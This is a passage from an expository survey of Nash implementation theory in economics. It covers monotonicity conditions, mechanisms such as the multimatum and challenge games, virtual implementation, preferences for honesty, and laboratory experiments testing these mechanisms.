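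The library is an awkward outcome for Cara. In general, an outcome c in L_j(a, θ) is awkward for player j if there is a state in which the rule doesn't select c, even though c is j's best choice from that set and everybody else's first choice overall. No mechanism that implements the rule can let j reach c by deviating alone from an equilibrium that leads to a in θ. The solution is to remove awkward outcomes from the set a dissenter can choose from.

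This makes it harder to keep false announcements from being equilibria, because a player with fewer possible rewards has fewer reasons to object. The rule must therefore satisfy monotonicity with the reduced sets in place of the lower contour sets, a condition that Maskin and Sjostrom call strong monotonicity. Maskin's example satisfies this condition. Cara can now obtain only the garden by dissenting from the announcement of X, but as long as the garden doesn't fall in Ann's or Ben's ranking, they still form a majority for it.

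The individually rational rule selects every outcome that nobody ranks below a fixed status quo. It also gives each player a veto, but it has no awkward outcomes. If it selects a, player j ranks the status quo no higher than a, so the status quo is in j's lower contour set at a. Suppose preferences change so that c is j's best choice from that set and everyone else's first choice. Then nobody ranks c below the status quo, so the rule selects c.

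Moore and Repullo (1990), in *Nash Implementation*, gave the first condition that is both necessary and sufficient with three or more players. Tomas Sjöström's equivalent condition (1991) is easier to check because it comes with a procedure:

1. Remove every outcome that all players rank first in some state where the rule does not select it. If the mechanism could ever produce such an outcome, it would be an equilibrium outcome in that state. Repeat this until there are none left.
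2. Remove the awkward outcomes from each player's lower contour sets.
3. Check whether these removals have made another outcome a player's best remaining choice in some state, and therefore awkward. If so, remove it too, and continue until nothing changes.
4. Test monotonicity with the sets that remain.

Vladimir Danilov (1992) asked instead which outcomes a dissenter needs. He called c essential for player j in L_j(a, θ) if, in some state, the rule selects c and j's lower contour set for c lies inside L_j(a, θ). The library is not essential for Cara in the example, because the rule selects it only when she ranks it above everything else. He proved that with three or more players and all strict rankings possible, a rule is implementable if and only if it is monotonic when only essential outcomes are counted. Korpela (2010), in *Nash implementation theory*, combined Moore and Repullo's result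 with the idea behind Sjöström's procedure to get another simple exact condition.

Hervé Moulin showed in 1983 that monotonicity alone is necessary and sufficient for implementing a voting rule that treats all options alike, provided there are at least three players and all strict rankings are possible.

### Two players and two conflicting reports

Suppose Ann reports state 1 and Ben reports state 2. Without a third player, the designer can't tell who is lying, but still has to assign some outcome b to this pair of reports. If the true state is 1, Ben is lying, so b must be no better for him than the outcome of telling the truth. If the true state is 2, Ann is lying, so b must be no better for her than the outcome of telling the truth. There may be no outcome that meets both conditions.

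Such a mechanism does exist when two players are dividing goods, because the designer can give both of them nothing. Maskin and Sjostrom describe one in which Ann and Ben each announce a division and a state. If they announce the same division and state, and the rule selects that division in that state, they get it. If Ann disagrees with Ben about her own tastes but not about his, she gets the bundle she asks for and he gets nothing, provided that if he were right about her tastes, she would like her bundle no more than the one he proposed for her. Ben can challenge Ann in the same way, and in all other cases both get nothing. This mechanism fully implements any monotonic rule that always gives each player something.

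The prospects are much worse for voting. If two players may hold any strict rankings, only a dictatorship is both implementable and weakly Pareto optimal. Moore and Repullo also found the exact condition for implementation with two players, a case that matters for contracts and bargaining, but the condition can be difficult to check.

Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, extend the impossibility to the choice of a point on a line, such as the location of a bus stop on a street. They consider continuous mechanisms, in which a small change in a message causes only a small change in the outcome, and show that every such mechanism that implements a Pareto-optimal rule in Nash equilibrium makes one player a dictator.

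The proof starts from any pair of messages and the outcome y it produces. Suppose neither player can reach some point x by changing only their own message. By continuity, they can't reach points very close to x either. There are then preferences under which both players like x best and like y best among all points outside this small region around x. The messages are an equilibrium under these preferences, although both players prefer x to y. So at least one player must be able to reach each point. The rest of the proof shows that it must be the same player for every point.

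Echenique and Núñez get around this result by letting the players move in turn. They aim to implement a compromise rule, which picks the outcome that makes the less satisfied player as satisfied as possible. A player's satisfaction with an outcome is the share of all outcomes that the player ranks no higher than that one.

Suppose Ann and Ben live at opposite ends of the street and each wants the bus stop as close as possible. The compromise is the midpoint, which gives each a share of one half. If Ben moves to the midpoint, the compromise shifts to a third of the way along from Ann's end, where both shares are two thirds. The midpoint has only risen in Ben's ranking, yet the rule no longer chooses it. The rule therefore violates monotonicity, so no mechanism can implement it in Nash equilibrium.

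In the multimatum, Ann first offers a set of locations. Ben can pick one of them, or reject the offer and propose a set at least as large, from which Ann must pick. When they live at opposite ends of the street, Ann does best to offer her own half. Ben takes the midpoint, because if he counters with the other half, Ann will pick the midpoint anyway. If Ann offers only the 40% nearest to her, Ben counters with the 40% nearest to him, and the closest stop she can pick is 60% of the way from her end. If she offers the 60% nearest to her, he takes that same point.

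The equilibrium concept is subgame perfection, which requires each player's plan to be a best response at every point in the game, even points that play doesn't reach. Echenique and Núñez prove that the multimatum fully implements the compromise under this concept, provided that each player would benefit from some small move away from the compromise. The designer doesn't need to know the players' preferences but must choose how to measure the size of a set. With a suitable measure, any Pareto-optimal outcome that is neither player's favourite becomes the compromise.

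If the players can pay each other, a designer can use the mechanism in *Price & Choose* (2022), where one player sets prices for the options and the other chooses one.

### The trouble with the numbers

Critics object to the last part of Maskin's mechanism, which rules out bad equilibria by putting players in a contest that has no stable way to play. In the table, Ann and Ben could go on changing their numbers forever. Another common version, the integer game, has the same problem. Players may name any whole number and the highest wins, so the losers would always have done better to name a higher one. Equilibrium theory can't predict what people would do in such a contest, so it gives only weak support to the claim that the contest will keep them away from bad outcomes.

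The version with numbers from 1 to n does have an equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies, choosing their messages at random with fixed probabilities. This equilibrium can be bad. Suppose the true state is 2, Ann announces the garden and state 2, and Ben and Cara announce the playground and state 1. None of these pairs is valid, so no single player can create a consensus or a lone dissent by switching. If each neighbour picks a number from 1 to 3 with equal chances, everyone wins a third of the time whatever number they choose, so nobody can do better than to name their favourite and pick a number at random. The council therefore gets the garden a third of the time when it wants the playground.

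Maskin's later version of the mechanism removes such equilibria. It uses the integer game and also lets each player specify in advance what they would ask for after every possible agreement among the others. If the others randomize over finitely many numbers, a player can name a higher one and win every contest, which rules out bad mixed equilibria. But the mechanism must let players name numbers with no upper limit, and critics object to this feature.

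A finite mechanism can't always make every equilibrium a desired one. Matthew Jackson (1992) gave an example with two players, four outcomes and two states. Player 1 ranks a first and b second in both states, with c and d tied for last. Player 2 ranks a, b, d, c in the first state. In the second state, player 2 ranks b first and a second, with c and d tied for last. The designer wants a in the first state and c in the second, and this choice function is monotonic.

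Take any finite mechanism that gives a as an equilibrium outcome in the first state, and consider it in the second state:

1. Drop every message that leads to c or d whatever the other player sends. Some messages remain, because the mechanism can produce a.
2. The remaining game is finite, so by Nash's theorem it has an equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies.
3. This equilibrium must lead to a or b with positive probability. Otherwise either player could gain by choosing a reply that produces a or b against some message the other actually uses.
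4. The dropped messages lead only to outcomes that both players rank last, so putting them back gives nobody a reason to switch. The full mechanism therefore has an equilibrium that sometimes produces a or b when the designer wants c.

Maskin and Sjostrom write that these mechanisms are not meant to be realistic and that applications call for much simpler ones. This is a fair defence of Maskin's theorem as an account of what is possible. But if the theorem depends on contests that nobody knows how to play, some rules it classes as implementable may have no usable mechanism that implements them.

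### A finite mechanism with lotteries and fines

Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima*, study a designer who can use lotteries and payments. They show that, under their assumptions, a finite mechanism can implement a social choice function in Nash equilibrium, including mixed-strategy equilibria, exactly when the function is monotonic. In every equilibrium, the players get the desired outcome and nobody pays anything.

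Fining disagreement is not enough to rule out all bad equilibria. Chen and colleagues describe a mechanism for three or more players in which each player reports a state, and fines make every disagreement unstable. Every equilibrium without randomization then gives the right outcome, but there are still bad equilibria in which players randomize.

Their main mechanism asks each player for two reports, the first on the player's own preferences and the second on everybody's. The designer then draws two players in random order, say Ann and then Ben, and uses Ben's first report to check Ann's second, which is treated as a claim about the state. Ben challenges the claim if he prefers some test outcome to the claimed state's outcome under the preferences he reports, but not under those Ann attributes to him. When several test outcomes are available, the designer uses the one that is best for Ben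 according to his first report, so he can't gain by misreporting his preferences.

- If Ann's and Ben's second reports agree and Ben does not challenge, the designer carries out the function for the state they report.
- If Ann's second report describes a combination of preferences that can't occur, the designer uses a "dictator lottery", explained below.
- In all other cases, the designer uses a dictator lottery with a small probability. Otherwise Ben gets his test outcome if he has challenged, and the function's outcome for Ann's claimed state if he has not.

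For a dictator lottery, the designer picks Ann or Ben at random and uses the lottery that suits that player's first report. The designer chooses the lotteries beforehand so that each player strictly prefers the one meant for their true preferences. Players therefore have a strict incentive to be honest in their first reports whenever those reports might matter. Every lottery also includes a fine so large that all players would rather have any ordinary outcome.

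The designer compares the descriptions of Ben in Ann's and Ben's second reports. If they differ, Ben pays a fine. Ann receives a payment if her description matches Ben's first report and pays a fine if it doesn't. The same rules apply to every pair of players, and each fine or payment is larger than anything a player could gain by changing the outcome.

The proof that every equilibrium works has three steps.

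1. Truth spreads. If Ben's first report is certain to be honest, everyone else describes him truthfully in their second reports, because the payments make any other description a losing one. Ben must then describe himself in the same way to avoid a fine.
2. The second reports agree. If all first reports are honest, the first step makes all second reports true. If somebody sometimes lies in a first report, the lie must have no effect on the outcome, since otherwise honesty would be strictly better. That is possible only if the second reports agree and nobody challenges them.
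3. Nobody challenges the agreed state. A challenge would bring the lotteries into play, so all first reports would be honest, and by the first step the agreed state would be the true one. But no honest player can challenge the truth, because a test outcome must be better under the player's real preferences than under the ones the others describe, and here the two are the same.

If the agreed state led to the wrong outcome, monotonicity guarantees that some player would have a test outcome and a reason to challenge. So the outcome is right, and nobody pays because the second reports agree.

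In the neighbours' state 2, suppose everyone's second report says state 1. If Ben's first report is honest, it challenges that claim whenever the designer draws him to check it, which happens a third of the time. He then gets the playground unless the designer uses a costly lottery, and the designer makes that risk too small to deter him. In the other draws the council still builds the garden, because Ann and Cara have nothing to challenge. Ben still does better by challenging the lie than by going along with it, so the lie is not an equilibrium.

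The result assumes that an extra unit of money is worth the same to a player whatever the outcome, that players judge lotteries by their expected utility, and that there are finitely many states. The designer must also know how much the outcomes could matter to the players in order to set the fines, and must be able to collect them. Lotteries and money enlarge the set of outcomes, which makes monotonicity easier to satisfy because there are more possible test outcomes. No finite mechanism implements the function in Jackson's example because the example has no money. If his players also valued money as assumed here, a finite mechanism would implement it.

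Large fines are a problem if players can't or won't pay them, even if nobody has to pay in equilibrium. Chen and colleagues prove that with three or more players the fines can be as small as the designer likes, provided that the function is monotonic when test outcomes can be lotteries but can't include money. They use a technique that Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima introduced in 1994. The designer spreads the decision over many rounds of reports. Each report then affects only a small part of the outcome, so a small fine outweighs any gain from lying. *Direct Implementation with Evidence* (2021) uses the same technique when players can support their reports with evidence.

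For rules that may select several outcomes, Chen and colleagues again need at least three players. Each player must also name the outcome to carry out, and the players might randomize between an outcome that somebody would challenge and one that nobody would. To prevent this, the mechanism fines a player whose proposal someone else challenges, but lets players challenge their own proposals for free.

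Like Maskin's, the mechanism assumes that the players know each other's preferences, but it tolerates slight uncertainty about them. As this uncertainty shrinks to zero, the outcome of every equilibrium approaches the desired one.

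## Ways past monotonicity: moves in sequence, refined equilibria, near-certain outcomes and honest players

Suppose a buyer and a seller sign a contract for an item before they know its quality. Both will later learn whether the buyer values it at 14 or 10, but a court will not. They want the price to equal the buyer's value, so that the seller gains from investing in quality. This rule violates monotonicity. When the value rises from 10 to 14, buying at a price of 10 falls in nobody's ranking, because the buyer wants the item more and the seller cares only about the money. A Nash-implementable rule that selects a price of 10 for the poor item must therefore also select it for the good one.

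Moore and Repullo (1988) point out in *Subgame Perfect Implementation* that a town has the same problem if it wants to charge households according to how much they value a new bridge. If one household's willingness to pay rises from 1 to 100, the bridge at the old contributions only becomes more attractive to its members, so under monotonicity the town cannot charge that household more.

A designer can implement rules that are not monotonic by making the players move in turn, assuming that players avoid strategies that can only hurt them, accepting a small chance of a wrong outcome, or relying on the players' reluctance to lie.

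### A challenge and a test

In Moore and Repullo's mechanism, one player makes a report, another can challenge it, and the challenge is settled by a choice that reveals who was right. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) works through a version for the buyer and seller, with a third party who collects fines.

1. The buyer announces "high" or "low". If he says "high", he pays 14 and the game ends.
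2. If he says "low", the seller can accept this, in which case he pays 10, or challenge him.
3. If she challenges, he pays a fine of 9 and may buy the item for 6. If he buys it, the seller receives the 6 and his fine. If he refuses, she pays a fine of 9 too, and a coin toss decides who gets the item.

| | Value is 14 | Value is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's gain from taking the offer at 6 | 8 | 4 |
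| Buyer's gain from refusing it | 7 | 5 |
| Seller's payoff if she challenges "low" | 15 | At most −4 |
| Seller's payoff if she accepts "low" | 10 | 10 |
| Buyer's final payoff from saying "low" | −1 | 0 |
| Buyer's final payoff from saying "high" | 0 | −4 |

The first two rows leave out the buyer's fine, which he has already paid when the offer arrives. He takes the offer only if the item is worth 14, so the seller gains by challenging a lie and loses by challenging the truth. The buyer foresees this and tells the truth.

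This reasoning, like the multimatum, relies on subgame perfection, which requires plans to be best responses even at points that play doesn't reach. Nash equilibrium alone would allow the buyer to lie when the value is 14. The buyer could say "low" and plan to refuse the offer at 6. The seller, expecting a refusal, would not challenge, and neither would gain by changing only their own plan. Subgame perfection rules out this empty threat because a buyer who faced the offer would take it.

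Monotonicity requires somebody's ranking to change between the desired outcome and some other outcome. Here the buyer's ranking changes between two outcomes that nobody wants, buying for 6 after a fine and tossing a coin after a fine. The challenge links the report to this choice. Moore and Repullo prove that a rule can be implemented in subgame-perfect equilibrium only if such a chain exists. Chains like this almost always exist if there is a divisible good, such as money, that everybody wants. Three stages are then enough.

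When players value money in the same way in every state, the designer can use this challenge on each player in turn. Only one other person needs to know each player's preferences. With three or more players, the fines can go to a player who isn't involved in the dispute, so no money leaves the group. Moore and Repullo's mechanism for the general case is much less attractive. It repeats the contest of numbers at every stage, and they present it to show what is possible, not as a realistic mechanism.

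### Slight doubt about the value

So far the buyer and seller have been certain of the value, and certain that the other is too. Aghion and colleagues instead give each of them a private signal of the quality that is almost always right, and keep the rest of the game the same.

Suppose the buyer's impression is much more reliable than the seller's. If buyers always told the truth, a seller who heard "low" would conclude that the buyer had a bad impression. Even if her own impression was good, she would trust his, expect him to refuse the offer at 6, and not challenge. A buyer with a good impression could then say "low" and pay 10 for an item worth 14. So telling the truth is not an equilibrium, however small the doubt. There is also no equilibrium in which the players behave almost as they would if there were no doubt.

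Another pattern of doubt creates an equilibrium in which the buyer always says "low" and the seller never challenges. Suppose that when the two impressions differ, the bad one is usually right. The buyer can treat an unexpected challenge as a sign that the seller has a bad impression, and conclude that the item is worth 10. He then does best to refuse the offer, so the seller does best not to challenge. The buyer's threat to refuse, which used to be empty, is now credible, and he pays 10 for nearly every good item.

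Aghion and colleagues prove a general version for games with finitely many states and strategies. If a sequential mechanism implements a rule that violates monotonicity, some arbitrarily small doubts create an equilibrium with a wrong outcome. The theorem leaves open whether the good equilibrium survives and whether players would choose the bad one. Their stronger result, that truth-telling breaks down, covers mechanisms of Moore and Repullo's type.

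*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, objects that this analysis allows too many kinds of doubt, since people usually know their own preferences better than others do. The objection is reasonable against the equilibrium in which the buyer always says "low", because there he disregards his own good impression in favor of what he thinks the seller has seen. But it doesn't restore truth-telling in this game, because truth-telling breaks down precisely when the buyer is better informed than the seller.

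### Strategies that can only hurt

A strategy is weakly dominated if some other strategy is never worse for the player and sometimes better. In an undominated Nash equilibrium, nobody uses such a strategy. A change in preferences may preserve a Nash equilibrium but make one of its strategies weakly dominated, and a designer can use this to rule out that equilibrium.

We adapt an example from Chung and Ely (2002), *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, to two of the neighbours. Ann always ranks library, garden, playground. Ben ranks garden, playground, library in state 4 and garden, library, playground in state 5. The council wants the garden in state 4 and the library in state 5, when Ben minds it less. This rule violates monotonicity because the garden is Ben's favourite in both states and Ann's ranking never changes. The council has Ann choose a row while Ben chooses a column.

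| | Ben: left | Ben: right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: top | garden | garden |
| Ann: bottom | playground | library |

In state 4 the only equilibrium is top and left. Ben prefers the playground to the library, so Ann can't get the library and settles for the garden. Top and left is still an equilibrium in state 5, but "left" is now dominated for Ben, because it gives him the same outcome as "right" if Ann chooses the top row and his last choice if she chooses the bottom one. If Ben chooses "right" for this reason, Ann chooses the bottom row and they get the library.

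Palfrey and Srivastava (1991) prove that with three or more players, a designer can use this method to implement any rule that satisfies no veto power, as long as no player can be indifferent among all the outcomes. Their result covers the Pareto rule and several common voting rules. But Maskin and Sjostrom explain that the mechanism Palfrey and Srivastava use includes infinite chains of messages, each dominated by the next. A player who avoids dominated messages can therefore rule out every message in a chain without finding one to send.

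Matthew Jackson, Palfrey and Srivastava later found a simple mechanism without such chains for dividing goods. With two players, each reports both players' preferences. A player gets nothing if the two reports disagree about the other player's preferences. Otherwise, the player gets what the rule gives them under the other's report. Each player may instead name two possible divisions, but then gets nothing, while the other gets whichever of the two is better for them according to the preferences they reported for themselves. Naming divisions is plainly a bad idea, yet players have a reason to report their own preferences honestly only because the other might do it. Maskin and Sjostrom call this the mechanism's most disturbing feature.

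Slight doubt can undo this method too. Suppose Ann always knows the state, but Ben is occasionally wrong when he thinks it is 5. "Left" is then no longer dominated for him, because Ann might choose the bottom row in state 4 but not in state 5, and in state 4 "left" would then give him the playground instead of the library. She has no reason to do this, but the possibility means that "left" is sometimes his better choice. Top and left is therefore an undominated equilibrium in both states, and the council gets the garden when it wants the library. Chung and Ely prove that when players are never indifferent between outcomes, only monotonic choice functions survive this kind of doubt under any mechanism.

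Their proof works only if players are unsure of their own preferences. If Ben is certain how he ranks the options, "left" remains dominated no matter how unsure he is about Ann. So the objection matters little for a vote about a garden, where people know what they like, but much more for contracts. In Chung and Ely's example, an employee's effort determines a firm's future profits, and the employee may know slightly better than the employer what those profits will be.

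### Tearing up the contract

Many mechanisms deter lies with the threat of an outcome that is bad for everybody, but players who reach that outcome have a reason to agree on something better. Suppose that in the buyer and seller's game the coin toss leaves the item with the seller, who has no use for it. She could then sell it to the buyer, and they might split the gain evenly. When the value is 14, the buyer now expects 10.5 from refusing the offer at 6, since he gets 14 if he wins the toss and 7 if he loses. Taking the offer gives him only 8. He would refuse, so the seller doesn't challenge him, and he can call every item low-quality.

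The designer can fix this game by lowering the test price to 3 and raising the fines to 12, as long as the third party collects them. Some other rules cannot be fixed. Maskin and Sjostrom retell a 1999 example from Maskin and Moore with two players and three outcomes, a, b and c.

| State | Player 1's ranking | Player 2's ranking | Designer wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | a, c, b | c, a, b | a |
| θ′ | a, c, b | b, a, c | b |

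If the players can't renegotiate, the designer can let player 2 choose between a and b. But in state θ both players prefer c to b, and if they would renegotiate from b to c, player 2 will choose b to end up with c.

A more elaborate game doesn't help. Suppose player 1 acts as if the state were θ and player 2 as if it were θ′. If the state is really θ, player 2 must not gain by acting as if it were θ′, so the game has to produce a, because b and c would both end up as c. But if the state is really θ′, player 1 can get a, their favourite, instead of b, their last choice, by acting as if it were θ. The argument assumes only that nobody gains by switching, so it also applies to stricter equilibrium concepts.

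A third person makes the problem much easier, because the designer can punish the other two at once by giving their goods to the third, who will not want to hand them back. Tomas Sjöström showed in 1999 that with three or more people dividing goods, a designer can implement any Pareto-optimal choice function that depends only on rankings and always gives everybody something. This holds for a wide range of ways the players might renegotiate. The result relies on undominated Nash equilibrium, so slight doubt about the state may still undermine it.

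### Almost always the right outcome

In Maskin's energy example, the authority wanted oil in state 1 and nuclear power in state 2. It failed because the states differ only in how Alice ranks coal and nuclear power, the two fuels she likes least. Lotteries can use that difference. Suppose that in state 1 the authority settles for a 97% chance of oil and a 1% chance of each of the other three fuels. Alice could then ask to move coal's 1% to nuclear power, which would benefit her in state 2 but hurt her in state 1. The lottery has therefore fallen in her ranking in state 2, so monotonicity no longer requires the authority to keep it.

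A designer virtually implements a rule if, however small the margin of error, some mechanism fully implements a rule within that margin of it. Hitoshi Matsushima developed this idea in a 1988 paper, as did Sen and Abreu (1991) in *Virtual Implementation in Nash Equilibrium*. Maskin and Sjostrom give a short proof that with three or more players, a designer can virtually implement every rule that depends only on how players rank lotteries.

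1. Replace each desired outcome with a nearby lottery that gives every option some chance.
2. Nobody has a favourite among such lotteries, because moving a little more probability to the best option always improves them. The no-veto-power condition therefore never comes into play.
3. If a player's ranking of lotteries changes anywhere, it changes next to every one of these lotteries, as Alice's did. The new rule is therefore monotonic, and Maskin's theorem applies.

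This proof relies on Maskin's mechanism, with its contest of numbers. Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, remove the contest. Each player reports their own preferences once and everybody's preferences many times, say 1,000. A small lottery gives each player a strict reason to be honest about themselves. Each of the 1,000 reports then decides a thousandth of the remaining probability, and the designer penalizes whoever is first to contradict what players reported about themselves. Even a small penalty outweighs any gain from changing one report. Nobody will therefore lie in the first report, so nobody wants to be the first to lie in the second, and so on through the last. Jain and Lombardi (2018) adapt the mechanism to rules that may select several outcomes, and their result covers equilibria in which players randomize.

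Because every step uses a strict incentive, a sufficiently small doubt about the state does not overturn it. But the method needs players who can follow a thousand steps of reasoning and trust the others to do the same. It also assumes that Alice's preference between a 1% chance of coal and a 1% chance of nuclear power doesn't depend on the other 98%, as expected-utility theory says. Aghion and colleagues cite an argument by Matthew Jackson that small departures from this assumption are enough to break the result.

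The authority must also be willing to carry out whatever the lottery picks. If it draws coal, Alice and Bob would both prefer oil in either state. With sequential mechanisms, the temptation to renegotiate arises only after somebody has deviated, but here it arises even when everyone has behaved as intended. A 1% chance of coal may be acceptable, but if the options include something like a dangerous reactor design, a designer who gives every option some chance will occasionally have to build it.

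### Players who would rather not lie

Holden, Kartik and Tercieux (2012), in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, assume that at least one player has a slight preference for telling the truth, which matters only when lying brings no gain. Two players each report the state. The designer carries out the outcome the rule selects for the state player 1 reports, and fines player 1 if the reports differ.

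Player 2's report affects neither the outcome nor their own money, so even the slightest preference for honesty makes the truth strictly best for them, whatever player 1 says. Player 1 can work this out and tells the truth too, to avoid the fine. These two steps rule out every other pair of reports, and each player need only know that the other will not use a strictly dominated strategy. The mechanism works for any choice function, as long as the designer can make player 1 worse off without affecting player 2.

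Relying on honest players works even when the players' rankings are the same in every state. The utilitarian council failed in that situation because every mechanism had the same equilibria whether Cara would gain 5 or 1 from the playground. Honest players prefer to report 5 when her gain is 5 and 1 when it is 1, so the equilibria can differ. The other three methods can't do this because they all need somebody's ranking to change.

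Even when players are honest, a simple scheme can have an equilibrium in which they lie. Holden and colleagues consider three honest players who each report one of three states. The designer follows the majority, and fines everybody heavily if all three reports differ. In the only equilibrium without randomization, everyone reports the truth. But if the true state is 1 and the players are indifferent between the outcomes for states 2 and 3, it is also an equilibrium for one player to report state 2 while the other two choose at random between 2 and 3. Anyone who switches to the truth risks a three-way split and the fine.

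The two-player mechanism that relies on honesty has a different weakness. Player 2 has almost nothing at stake, while player 1 may have a great deal, so a small bribe could persuade player 2 to go along with a lie. The designer also has to know how large a fine will be enough and, unless both players dislike lying, which one does.

Kartik and Tercieux, in *Implementation with Evidence*, explain why small preferences for honesty are so powerful. They let players support their reports with evidence, which may be harder to produce in some states than in others. The necessary condition for implementation is then evidence-monotonicity, which is weaker than Maskin's condition. When players slightly prefer honesty, a message is less attractive to them in states where it is false, so every choice function satisfies evidence-monotonicity.

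### Players who serve each other

*The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* proves that one form of altruism does not help a designer as much as honesty does. In a Berge equilibrium, named after the mathematician Claude Berge, the other players' choices are jointly the best they could make for each player, given what that player does. This produces cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two self-interested players betray each other although both would be better off cooperating.

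Suppose the council wants to implement the weak Pareto rule, and the neighbours may hold any strict rankings. In one state Ann ranks the garden last and Ben ranks it first. No other outcome is better for both, so the rule selects the garden and some equilibrium must produce it. In that equilibrium the others send the messages that are best for Ann given her own, but she still gets her last choice. Her message must therefore lead to the garden whatever the others send.

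In another state Ben ranks the playground last and Ann ranks it first. By the same reasoning, Ben has a message that leads to the playground whatever the others send. If Ann and Ben send these two messages together, the council would have to build both. So no mechanism implements the rule in Berge equilibrium, although Maskin's mechanism implements it when players are self-interested. A similar argument shows that the king-maker rule can't be implemented in Berge equilibrium either.

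When all strict rankings are possible, the only weakly Pareto-optimal rules implementable in Berge equilibrium are dictatorships, however many players there are. Every rule implementable in Berge equilibrium is also implementable in Nash equilibrium, but the converse is false. Berge implementation is harder because of combinations of messages that belong to different states. Under Nash equilibrium, these combinations restrict the designer only when there are two players, because with more players such a combination need not be one player's deviation from an equilibrium.

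In these results, players choose their strategies for each other's benefit, which differs from having preferences that include other people's welfare. Felix Bierbrauer and Nick Netzer, for instance, found in 2016 that a designer who knows how much weight players put on kindness can achieve Pareto-efficient outcomes. Their result is about partial implementation, so it doesn't rule out worse equilibria.

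## Do people reach the intended equilibrium? Laboratory tests and learning

The theorems so far assume that players find the intended equilibrium and expect everybody else to play it. Critics doubted this most for Maskin's mechanism, because of its integer game. *An experiment on Nash implementation* (Cabrales, Charness and Corchón, 2003) tested a version of the mechanism on 60 subjects in Barcelona.

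### Maskin's mechanism with real players

In each of ten rounds the experimenters drew a coloured card, which served as the state, and showed it to everyone. Subjects then played in groups of three that changed every round. In every state, each of the three possible outcomes was one player's best, another's second best and the third player's worst, paying them 1,500, 1,000 and 500 pesetas respectively.

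Each player announced a colour, an outcome and a number from 1 to 3. If at least two named the same colour, the group got the outcome the rule selects for that colour, with one exception: the player who got 1,500 pesetas from that outcome when that colour was the true one could change the result by dissenting. If all three named different colours, the contest of numbers decided the result. At the end the experimenters paid each subject for one round picked at random.

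The groups got the desired outcome in 68 of 100 plays. A designer who knew which colour would come up most often and always chose the outcome for that colour would have been right at most 60% of the time. But all three players told the truth, as the equilibrium requires, in only about 13% of plays.

| | No fine | Fine for pointless dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful when honesty all round pays 1,500 | 93% | 90% |
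| Truthful when honesty all round pays 1,000 | 55% | 66% |
| Truthful when honesty all round pays 500 | 23% | 44% |
| All three truthful | about 13% | about 20% |
| Group gets the desired outcome | 68% | 80% |

Telling the truth is an equilibrium, but two of the three players have no positive reason to stick to it. A player who stands to get 500 or 1,000 pesetas loses nothing by lying when the other two are honest, because a lone dissent from either of these players has no effect. If somebody else lies too, the lie may earn the player more. The second column is for a version that fines a lone dissenter 100 or 200 pesetas when the dissent could not change the outcome, which makes honesty strictly best for everyone in equilibrium. The share of plays that ended in the contest of numbers also fell, from 18% to 7%.

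The mechanism produced the intended outcome much more often than the players reached its equilibrium, because it only needs the favoured player and one other to tell the truth. Larger groups may have less room for error, since in a group of ten, nine would have to agree.

Complexity doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Subjects asked for their own best outcome 84% of the time, as anyone who understood the rules should. It is harder to explain why 23% of the worst-placed players told the truth when there was no fine, since lying would hardly ever have paid them less. Cabrales and colleagues suggest a taste for honesty, and some risk aversion among the other players, with only a little of each needed in their calibration.

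### Long chains of reasoning

Abreu and Matsushima's mechanisms replace the contest with many small decisions and a penalty for the first player to lie. *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, by Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, summarizes two experiments on these mechanisms. In one, Martin Sefton and Abdullah Yavas (1996) compared versions with 4, 8 and 12 stages. With only 4 stages, each one affects the outcome so much that the penalty doesn't outweigh the gain from lying. In theory, the 4-stage version should therefore fail and the longer ones should work, but in the laboratory the 4-stage version did best.

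Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002) then compared a simultaneous version with a sequential one that Jacob Glazer and Motty Perry had proposed. The predicted outcome was rare in both, and they concluded that people take only a few steps of this kind of reasoning. Nobody found a way to fix this within this family of mechanisms. Aghion and colleagues responded by studying a mechanism that needs only two steps.

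### Honest buyers who fear a challenge

Their game is close to the buyer and seller's mechanism from the previous section. An item is worth 70 or 20 to the buyer, who reports a value and pays half of it. If the seller challenges the report, the buyer pays a fine of 25 and is offered the item at 75 if he reported 70, or at 25 if he reported 20. If he accepts, the seller gets the price and the fine. If he refuses, the seller also pays 25 and nobody gets the item.

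The main sessions had 348 students in Melbourne, who earned about 51 Australian dollars on average. Each played ten rounds in which both sides knew the value and ten in which they were slightly unsure of it.

When the value was known, the last two stages went almost exactly as intended. Sellers challenged 93% of lies and about 4% of truthful high reports, and when sellers challenged a lie, buyers accepted the offer more than 90% of the time. Yet buyers with a good item still said it was worth 20 in 31% of cases, which their payoffs help to explain.

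| Buyer with an item worth 70 | Seller doesn't challenge | Seller challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Reports 70 | 35 | −25 |
| Reports 20 | 60 | 20 |

A buyer who lies always makes a profit, while an honest buyer who meets an unreasonable seller loses money. In a follow-up with 90 subjects, Aghion and colleagues paid people for stating their beliefs accurately. On average, buyers put the chance of a challenge at 30% after the truth and 59% after a lie, but the actual rates were 9% and 85%. Under those average beliefs, the expected payoff is about 37 from lying and 17 from telling the truth. At the actual rates, telling the truth pays slightly more, about 30 against 26.

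Even with experience, about a quarter of the buyers in the follow-up lied in each of the last ten rounds. A buyer who never reports 70 never finds out that sellers would have accepted that report. Game theorists call this pattern a self-confirming equilibrium, because the buyer's false belief is about a situation that his own play prevents.

Even among buyers who told the truth, most held beliefs under which lying would have earned them more. Much of the honesty in this experiment therefore came from the subjects themselves rather than the incentives, which gives some support to mechanisms that rely on a preference for truth.

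The fix was to forbid challenges to a report of 70. In four new sessions with 82 people, lying fell to 7% among those who had already played ten rounds. This simple version works only when just one party's preferences are in doubt, or when the two parties' preferences always change together. If both have something to report, neither can be exempt from challenge.

Buyers lied more often when players were slightly unsure of the value. The experimenters gave each player a private signal that was right 95% or 90% of the time, and buyers with a good signal lied in 46% and 52% of cases, respectively. Signals that were right 99% of the time led to about as many lies as the 95% ones. Banning challenges to high reports helped less under this uncertainty, and 27% still lied when signals were right 90% of the time.

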